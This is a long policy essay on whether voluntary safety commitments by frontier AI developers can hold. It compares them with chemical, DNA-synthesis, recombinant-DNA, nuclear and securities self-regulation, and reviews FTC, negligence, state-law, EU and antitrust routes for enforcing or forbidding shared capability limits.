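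Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least half marks for explaining how the company decides whether to release a model. All 12 scored below 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk the company would accept. So a reader can often find out who makes the decision, but not what would make that person refuse. None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

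In the Future of Life Institute's index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on their frameworks, from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, which have none. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

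*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of about 300 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (about 75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it somewhere less binding. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, improvements slightly outnumber weakenings, by about 250 to 230. The counts don't show whether a new reporting duty makes up for a lost promise to pause.

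Zhu also checked whether companies were open about what they had changed. For 64% of the changes, a reader of the company's own explanation could not tell which commitment had changed and in what direction. Counting vague mentions as disclosure lowers the figure to 30%. Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. For instance, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because AI models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently.

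### Promises on paper and changes in behaviour

These studies examine what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its tests, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document for reporting them. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds. The draft may never have bound the company, and the timing doesn't prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but they didn't limit Grok 4.

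*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a stronger kind of check, in which outsiders use secure access to non-public information to verify a company's claims. Such an audit could have established what xAI tested and when, but not what a company would have done if it had never made a promise.

Answering that requires a comparison group. Suppose the share of signatories that test their models for help with biological weapons rises from 40% to 70% after they sign a commitment. Over the same period, the share among companies that didn't sign rises from 10% to 35%. If both groups would otherwise have improved equally, the effect of signing is

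(70 − 40) − (35 − 10) = 5 percentage points.

Most of the improvement would have happened without the voluntary commitments. Nobody has convincingly compared AI developers that signed such commitments with developers that didn't, partly because nearly all the leading American developers signed the same ones. Researchers have made that comparison for the chemical industry.

### Chemicals and synthetic DNA

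In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a safety programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Its members had to follow codes on matters such as pollution, emergency planning and process safety, but in the early years they reported their own progress without an outside audit. The association could expel members, but in the programme's first decade it doesn't seem to have expelled any for poor performance.

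Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 factories owned by about 1,500 companies, some of which were members of the programme. Federal law required the factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

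Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, polluted more than average for their sectors when they joined, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole became cleaner over the decade, so studying members alone could have made the program look successful. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because some companies will join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

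Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme, but that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI developers respond to similar incentives, a shared standard may work better against accidents that embarrass the developer than against misuse that nobody can trace to its model.

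Responsible Care mainly governed how companies made chemicals. Companies that make DNA have tried to limit what they sell, which makes them a closer precedent for withholding AI capabilities. A laboratory can order DNA with almost any sequence, including parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. They refuse an order if they can't confirm that it has a legitimate purpose.

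The industry nearly settled on a weaker standard. A group of mostly German companies had drafted a code that required a human expert to review suspicious orders. DNA2.0 and Geneart, two of the larger companies, then proposed a cheaper method that used software to compare orders with a fixed list. After criticism, the consortium added human review. Competition on safety can therefore raise a standard when customers and critics are paying attention.

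The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes to order. A customer they refuse can try another supplier or use a benchtop machine that prints short pieces of DNA. As with open-weight models, the seller of such a machine can no longer inspect each request.

Screening has also failed at companies that practise it. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with simple tricks, such as attaching harmless DNA, and ordered them from 38 suppliers with the FBI's knowledge. They reported in 2024 that 36 suppliers had sent them. The test suggests that a limit most of an industry accepts can still be easy to get around if nobody regularly tests it and penalises failures, though it doesn't show how many amateurs the screening stops or discourages.

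For most of the consortium's history, the US government offered suppliers only voluntary guidance. In 2024 the Biden administration decided to require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. The idea of using research funding to enforce a safety rule was already half a century old. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy.

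### Genes, reactors and brokers

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put genes from cancer-causing and other animal viruses into bacteria. Researchers seem to have respected the request, although nobody could enforce it.

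About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February. They replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous would still have to wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it paid for. An institution that broke them could lose its funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried an unapproved gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980.

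The guidelines didn't legally bind private companies, though most said they followed them. They could also lead researchers to choose a different method. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria travelled to a high-security laboratory in Britain, because the rules required very strict containment for human genes. Genentech, a new company, built its insulin gene from chemicals, which faced looser rules, and made human insulin first. Developers might similarly get around a cap on pretraining by using methods it doesn't cover.

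Asilomar is the best example here of scientists stopping work they wanted to do. But the full moratorium lasted only about seven months, and none of them had a product on the market to lose. From 1978 the National Institutes of Health began to relax its guidelines as experience suggested most of the work was safer than people had feared. That makes the episode a success for caution, but it doesn't show whether the rules prevented a disaster.

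The American nuclear industry started to regulate itself after a near-disaster, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. That December, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so every company depended on how safely the worst operator ran its reactors.

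The institute inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other power companies. It keeps the plants' grades from the public, but its president presents them at meetings of the industry's chief executives. An executive whose plant gets a bad grade has to face competitors who know that the plant endangers their own business. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the institute's evaluations, so a bad grade can cost a company money.

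Peer pressure sometimes worked only with the government's help. The institute criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment of its management, and its top executives left. Rees argues that the institute could be so demanding partly because everyone knew the commission might step in if it failed.

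A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. Over two decades, reactors went from producing less than 60% of their maximum output to almost 90%. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body, was responsible for only part of this improvement, since the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and a reliable reactor earns more money. The institute's inspections also have gaps. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

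The nuclear companies were unusually well placed to cooperate. Most had a local monopoly on electricity, so a plant that closed for repairs rarely lost customers to another member. Nobody could open a cheaper reactor outside the scheme either, because every operator needed a licence from the commission.

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed AI body, regulates companies that compete with each other. A 1938 law allowed brokers to form associations that would police their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The largest of these merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments. FINRA bars or suspends hundreds of people in a typical year, and a broker who loses membership generally can't keep dealing with the public.

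These powers work better against individual offenders than against a practice that benefits most members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 large Nasdaq stocks hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the dealers, who had a lot of influence within it. An AI standards body might likewise punish one lab for breaking a rule but never object to a threshold that all the labs had set too high.

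The Council on Foreign Relations notes that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, but even a board like this can drift from public priorities as its members acquire conflicts of interest. Individual misconduct hasn't disappeared either. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a misconduct record. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many of them found work at another firm.

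### What the stronger schemes had in common

The table compares the five schemes, with AI in the last row.

| Scheme | Could it punish members? | Could outsiders undercut it? | Was a regulator behind it? | What did it limit? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Not at first; loss of federal funding from 1976 | Private companies could, but most said they complied | Yes, from 1976 | Which experiments scientists did, and how | Researchers complied; no known disaster |
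| Nuclear institute | Yes, through peer pressure, insurance costs and referral to the regulator | No, operators needed a licence | Yes | How companies ran reactors | Large improvement, with several causes |
| Responsible Care | Expulsion in theory | Yes | Only general environmental law | Mostly how companies made chemicals | Pollution fell more slowly than among non-members; fewer accidents |
| FINRA | Yes, with fines and bans | Rarely, since most brokers had to join | Yes | Who could sell investments, and how | Regular punishment, but some serious failures |
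| DNA screening | Weakly | Yes | Mostly voluntary guidance | What companies sold, and to whom | Wide participation, but easy to evade in a 2024 test |
| AI, December 2026 | Not under the White House accord | Yes | Some legal powers, but none that enforces the accord | Mostly how companies test and monitor models | Too early to judge |

Each of the three stronger schemes had a regulator's backing and controlled something its members needed: federal research money, a reactor licence or the right to deal with investors. A chemical company could leave Responsible Care and keep selling chemicals, just as an AI developer could leave SAFA and keep selling its model.

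Like the nuclear companies, frontier AI developers are few, and an accident at one could lead to restrictions on all of them, as the Fable 5 suspension showed on a small scale. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, which the nuclear companies rarely did. Utilities also earned more when safer reactors ran for longer, whereas a developer that withholds a finished model gives up revenue, usually after paying for the training.

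The nuclear institute could inspect reactors while they were running. Outside testers usually see an AI model shortly before its release, when employees may already have been using it for some time. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to its internal use, and those tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were closer to a nuclear inspection, but no consequence had been set for a bad result.

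PYMNTS points out that the White House accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. The accord could still work if the results stay private, since the nuclear institute also keeps its grades from the public. But rival executives, the insurer and the regulator could all put pressure on the operator of a badly run reactor, whereas the accord sends an auditor's findings to a committee of the company's own board. If the companies shared their results with each other when they meet, they could create some of the same pressure without publishing anything sensitive.

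A shared inspector for AI labs would also carry risks that FINRA doesn't. The three specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations warn that a body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They also warn that a certificate issued at one moment is a poor guide to a system that keeps changing. This is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear reactors, because an AI model can be replaced much faster.

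The least encouraging part of the comparison is that the successful schemes required little lasting commercial sacrifice. The nuclear institute made power generation safer without asking its members to produce less electricity, and FINRA made stockbroking more honest without capping how many shares a broker may sell. The scientists who observed the moratorium gave up more, but only for a short time and before a commercial market existed. DNA screening limits sales directly, but dangerous orders are a tiny share of the business, so refusing them costs little revenue.

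AI developers' restrictions on hacking are similar, because the companies can still sell everyone a model that writes ordinary software. These precedents give some reason to think that restrictions on narrow skills could last, but much less reason to think that an industry agreement to stop improving its main product would.

### How much five cases can prove

The five cases don't show which of the three conditions mattered, because the conditions varied together. The three stronger schemes all had real penalties, few outsiders and a regulator, at least after the government adopted the Asilomar rules. Responsible Care and DNA screening were weak on all three. The regulator might have made the difference, or it might have helped only by keeping outsiders from undercutting members. A case with a strong regulator and many outsiders would help decide between these explanations, but none of the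 five has both.

The pattern could also be a coincidence. There are ten ways to choose three schemes out of five. If having a regulator made no difference, the three schemes with one would still turn out to be the three strongest

1 / 10 = 10%

of the time. Even that figure is too favourable, because people usually pick precedents when they already know how the story ended. "Success" also means something different in each case, from fewer reactor shutdowns to the absence of a disaster that might never have happened.

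From 1934 the big Hollywood studios enforced a code on sex, crime and religion in films, and for about 20 years it strongly limited what Americans could see in a cinema. No federal regulator backed the code, although the studios feared that the government might create one. They could enforce the code because they owned many of the best cinemas and fined members that showed a film without approval. In 1948 the Supreme Court found that the studios had broken competition law, and they had to sell their cinemas. Independent cinemas could then show unapproved films, and the code gradually weakened.

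## Whether the law would enforce or forbid a shared limit

AI developers that agree to withhold a dangerous model could face a competition lawsuit, as the Hollywood studios did. Four of the AI developers' subscribers have already filed one. Other areas of law could help a voluntary limit last, because a company that breaks a public promise may be held legally responsible.

### Broken promises and careless releases

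The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, can act against a company that deceives its customers. It has to show that a statement, even a voluntary one, was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their choices. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that this could give the White House accord some legal force. A lab that publicly promises to hire an outside auditor and secretly doesn't may have deceived the people who pay for its models.

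The FTC has used this power over a voluntary industry code before. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, without admitting that it had. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow the online advertising industry's privacy code. The FTC could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. After a first deception, the FTC can usually get only an order to stop, and can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

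The FTC can use a deception claim to hold a company to whatever it promised. The accord contains no capability level, so a claim based on it could enforce only a procedure. If a developer promised never to sell the public a model that writes exploits and then quietly sold one, the FTC could enforce that promise as a capability limit. But the developer could avoid the claim by announcing the change first, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. The FTC might also struggle to show that the promise affected customers' choices, since someone who buys a coding assistant may not care whether it helps a stranger attack a hospital.

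This route also rewards vague promises, because a company that promised a precise maximum score would be much easier to sue. The accord calls for "robust" internal controls, and the Cato Institute asks whether a clean audit would protect a lab from a lawsuit and who would decide what counts as robust.

A person who suffers harm can sue a company for failing to take reasonable care, whether or not the company had promised to take it. Courts consider what others in the industry do when deciding what was reasonable. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. Two tugs had each lost a coal barge in a storm off New Jersey. With working radios, their captains would have heard warnings to shelter, but few tug companies supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt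 a sensible precaution.

An industry standard is therefore evidence of reasonable care but not a full defence. If most frontier labs block exploit writing and one doesn't, a victim's lawyer can point to the others, even if that lab never signed anything. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might come to treat the accord as such a custom, though it would take lawsuits to find out. Even if every lab sells exploit writing, a court can still find them all careless.

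Hand later put the test for carelessness into a formula. A company should take a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm it removes, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose blocking exploit writing would cost a developer $40 million in sales and cut the chance of a $5 billion attack from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is 0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million, so releasing the model without the block looks negligent. Now suppose attackers can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. The block might then cut the chance only from 3% to 2.5%, for an expected saving of $25 million. That is less than the block costs, so leaving it out no longer looks negligent. An open model can therefore weaken the legal reason for a limit as well as the commercial one.

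Victims would also have to prove that the attacker used that model and would have failed without it. Many would have lost only money, and American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. Because lawsuits come after an attack, the threat of one can deter a release but can't set a numerical capability limit for developers to stay below.

Customers could avoid some of these problems by writing a standard into their contracts. If a developer broke the standard, a bank could sue without having to prove that anybody was careless. Tam advises businesses to check their agreements with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations, although customers mostly care about reliability.

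### State laws that enforce a company's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) goes further than a deception claim. Since January 2026, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company sets its capability thresholds and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a company violates its framework.

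A voluntary capability limit can become enforceable in California, but the company still chooses the limit. It can also change the limit, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement is useful because companies have often weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining what they changed, but they can still weaken them.

SB 53 could also give a body like SAFA some influence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of a later California bill, summarises SB 53 as requiring each framework to describe how the company approaches "industry-consensus best practices". If SAFA published a cyber threshold that most labs accepted, a Californian developer would have to address it publicly, though presumably it could do so by explaining why it had chosen a different threshold.

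New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and mostly follows California's model. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was removed in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar ban. Both legislatures had voted for something closer to a limit on releases, but both states ended up with laws about publishing and reporting.

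Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam. The audits make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules unnoticed. But they enforce a procedure, so a developer with a very high threshold could pass every year. Connecticut's narrower law focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

California took a different approach to auditors in SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The enacted text (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A company can pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending auditors that have conflicts of interest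 or mislead the agency.

No developer has to hire one of these auditors, and the law creates no liability just for missing a standard. The law matters mainly when somebody sues over harm from an AI system. An audit that followed a recognised standard is then "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is close to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have helped developers more. It would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This presumption would have given labs a strong reason to get certified, but it would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to them.

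Congress could still override state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the federal FRONTIER Act bill so that it would replace only state laws that are less strict. Her version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors.

### The European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Those that refuse have to show the Commission some other way that they comply.

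Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories.

The safety chapter comes closer to setting a capability limit than the American state laws do. For each severe risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, a signatory must define measurable tiers based partly on what its models can do. At least one tier must be one that the current model has not reached. The signatory must also say in advance what would make a risk acceptable, and it may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model, even one it never sells, only if it judges the risks acceptable.

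The company still writes the tiers and makes the judgement, as under the Seoul commitments, but the Commission can reject a weak framework. If it rejected several frameworks for the same reason, a common European limit could develop without the companies agreeing on one. That limit could also reach Meta, because the Act applies to it whether or not it signed the code.

| Route | What can lead to a penalty or damages | Does it enforce a capability limit? |
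|---|---|---|
| FTC deception claim | Misleading customers about a promise | Only if the company promised one; the accord has none |
| Negligence | Harm that reasonable care would have prevented | Sometimes, but after the harm and without a fixed level |
| California SB 53 | Failing to publish a framework or breaking it | The company's own limit, which it can change |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar failures, from January 2027 | No common limit |
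| Illinois SB 315 | Failing to meet the audit duty, from 2028 | No, it enforces a procedure |
| California SB 813 | Nothing, for a developer that skips the audit | No, but an audit can count as evidence in court |
| EU code | Failing to meet the AI Act's duties | A rule for stopping, at a level the company proposes |

### When an agreement becomes a restraint of trade

None of these laws requires rivals to adopt the same capability limit. If they agree on one themselves, their agreement is subject to Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any business deal, so courts interpret it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

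Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm, such as higher prices or worse products. The companies can then show how the agreement helps competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

A few kinds of agreement, including agreements to fix prices or produce less, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts don't consider justifications for them. This is a danger for developers because, as Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), a coordinated pause is on its face an agreement among competitors to stop making and selling products.

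A pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for people. Developers who claim that competition in AI is too dangerous would be making a similar argument, though Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders.

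The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement, so the risk under Section 1 is low. If the labs sign a contract to pause together, the risk is high. Felstead also considers an arrangement in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests the models and triggers the pauses. That is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as notifying rivals and punishing anyone who cheats, are also the best evidence of an agreement.

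For a lawyer, the monitoring that would help developers trust each other also looks like a way to police a cartel.

How the labs frame a slowdown also matters. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the labs created trouble for themselves by calling for a slowdown when they could have proposed shared safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes promising to slow down together from doing joint safety research while each company sets its own schedule. The distinction is substantive because companies can still race to pass a shared test, but not to beat a shared release date.

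Some lawyers think even a slowdown could be legal. Clubic also reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run. He would defend them as *ancillary restraints*, limits that a legitimate joint project needs to work. Courts usually judge such restraints under the rule of reason. But this defense requires a joint project for the limit to serve. Shared testing might count, while a bare promise not to release anything probably wouldn't.

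An agreement can also break competition law by being too weak. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, while working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI labs could face the same problem if they treated a shared safeguard as the most any of them should do.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have filed a proposed class action against the companies that make these products. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. They date the coordination to July 2026, when leading labs signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

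The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, because similar behaviour isn't enough. The releases of October and November should help the companies, because evidence that no shared limit held them back is also evidence that they didn't conspire. Their defence would be weaker if a standards body succeeded in setting a shared limit.

Government encouragement wouldn't necessarily protect companies that agreed on a shared limit from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress hadn't authorised it. The signatories of the White House accord meet officials to discuss common standards, but those meetings don't give them Congress's authorisation.

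### What a standards body has to avoid

Rivals often write technical standards together, and courts usually accept this because standards can make products safer and easier to combine. Two Supreme Court cases show when courts do not accept it.

The first concerned a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, developed by a small company called Hydrolevel. An executive at the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, also helped run the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chairman sent back an answer suggesting that they were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the letter to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable because its volunteers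 had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had gained nothing and its leaders hadn't approved the letter.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), Indian Head wanted a private association's widely used electrical code to approve its plastic pipes for protecting wires in buildings. Most such pipes were steel. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, paid their costs and told them how to vote, and the association rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390. The law gives companies broad protection when they lobby a government, and the steel companies argued that they were only trying to influence a text that many governments would turn into law. The Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to a vote in a private association. It accepted that private standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with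 a financial interest from biasing the result.

SAFA would have to be careful on both counts. If an OpenAI employee on one of its committees answered a technical question in a way that made a Cohere model look unsafe, SAFA could be liable under *Hydrolevel* even if its board did not know. If the founding labs filled a vote on open-weight models with their own staff, they would be acting much like the steel companies. An independent majority on the board, which Hassabis wants, would therefore be a legal precaution as well as a way to win public trust.

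Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk for some bodies. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress extended to standards bodies in 2004, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying work, and a body that notifies the government in advance is liable for actual rather than triple damages. But to qualify, a standards body must be open and balanced and offer appeals, and the protection doesn't cover participating companies. SAFA might therefore be protected while Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not. Holland & Knight describes the existing safe harbours as only partial protection for agreements on pace.

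California's SB 813 gives competing AI companies a legally safer way to discuss standards, because it requires the state to convene working groups that include their engineers. Advising a government about its standards is much closer to protected lobbying than a private vote is. A separate agreement between the engineers about release dates would still be illegal.

### The search for an exemption

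Holland & Knight notes that Amodei wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that some useful coordination would need government support, and suggested "waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

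OpenAI was less interested in a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought the companies could work together on safety without one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The two companies may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies probably don't need a waiver to share tests, but they might need one to agree on a maximum capability.

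Regulators reacted coolly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was flexible enough and offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. That statement covers technical details such as the signs of an attack, but doesn't address whether rivals may agree on when to release a model.

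Most antitrust specialists seem to want clearer guidance rather than an exemption. That was the most common answer in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure a lab, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

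One of the experts worried that a regulator who approved a safety agreement would have to accept less competition in exchange for more safety, a trade the engineers' case seems to forbid. This is a good reason to doubt that guidance alone could protect a firm limit on releases.

The most direct solution is a bill that Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI to reduce certain security risks, including help with cyber, biological and other weapons, and systems that people can no longer control. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing first, but would not have to wait for its approval.

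To rely on the exemption, companies that are sued would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that only an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. The notice would stay secret, which would protect sensitive details but also keep customers from learning what their suppliers have agreed to.

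Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. No exemption appears to have become law by early December.

Legal uncertainty already hinders cooperation on safety. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation, and that legal reviews are an even bigger burden for start-ups. A clear rule might therefore help small companies as well as large ones.

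### Would a shared limit protect the largest developers?

Critics see the request for an antitrust exemption as an attempt by the leading AI companies to make their lead permanent. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called it a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies. The critics have good arguments, none of which depends on the companies acting in bad faith.

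If the leading labs all sell models that score 70 on some test and agree not to go higher, a challenger at 65 can catch up but never overtake them. It can't win customers with a better model, so it has to compete on price and reputation, where the leaders have an advantage. The leaders may also keep using stronger models internally.

Complying also takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 20% at one that earns $50 million.

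A shared standard could shut out open-weight developers completely. It might require a company to monitor its users, block dangerous requests and cut off anyone who misuses the model. Nobody can do this with a model people have downloaded, so every open model would fail, including one too weak to hurt anybody. The three labs planning SAFA mostly sell access to closed models, and would find such a standard easy to meet.

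aicentral, in *The "Safety" Cartel*, adds that a company that helps to set a threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. It also raises a concern about Project Glasswing, the coalition that got exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. ProMarket argues that the coalition itself risks breaking Section 1. A security company inside it had a tool that its competitors couldn't buy at any price. Restricting a dangerous model to trusted partners may be sensible, but somebody has to choose the partners, and being chosen is worth money.

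Supporters of shared limits can answer much of this by changing the design. Hassabis's exemption for models below a frontier score would spare most start-ups, and it is better than an exemption based on company size because a small company can also release a dangerous model. An independent board could set the threshold, and a public body could run the tests for free so that companies that can't afford a $10 million audit could still compete.

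Open standards would also help. If a standards body publishes its methods, lets outsiders propose changes and hears appeals, a rival can at least find out why its model failed. The venture capital firm a16z (2026), which invests in start-ups and has often opposed AI regulation, asks for legal protection for shared evaluations and open standards, but wants regulators to remain very suspicious of rivals that share plans for future output and innovation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, also asks for safe harbours for AI safety work. So some of the people most worried about big companies will accept shared tests, even if they reject agreements on how fast to develop AI.

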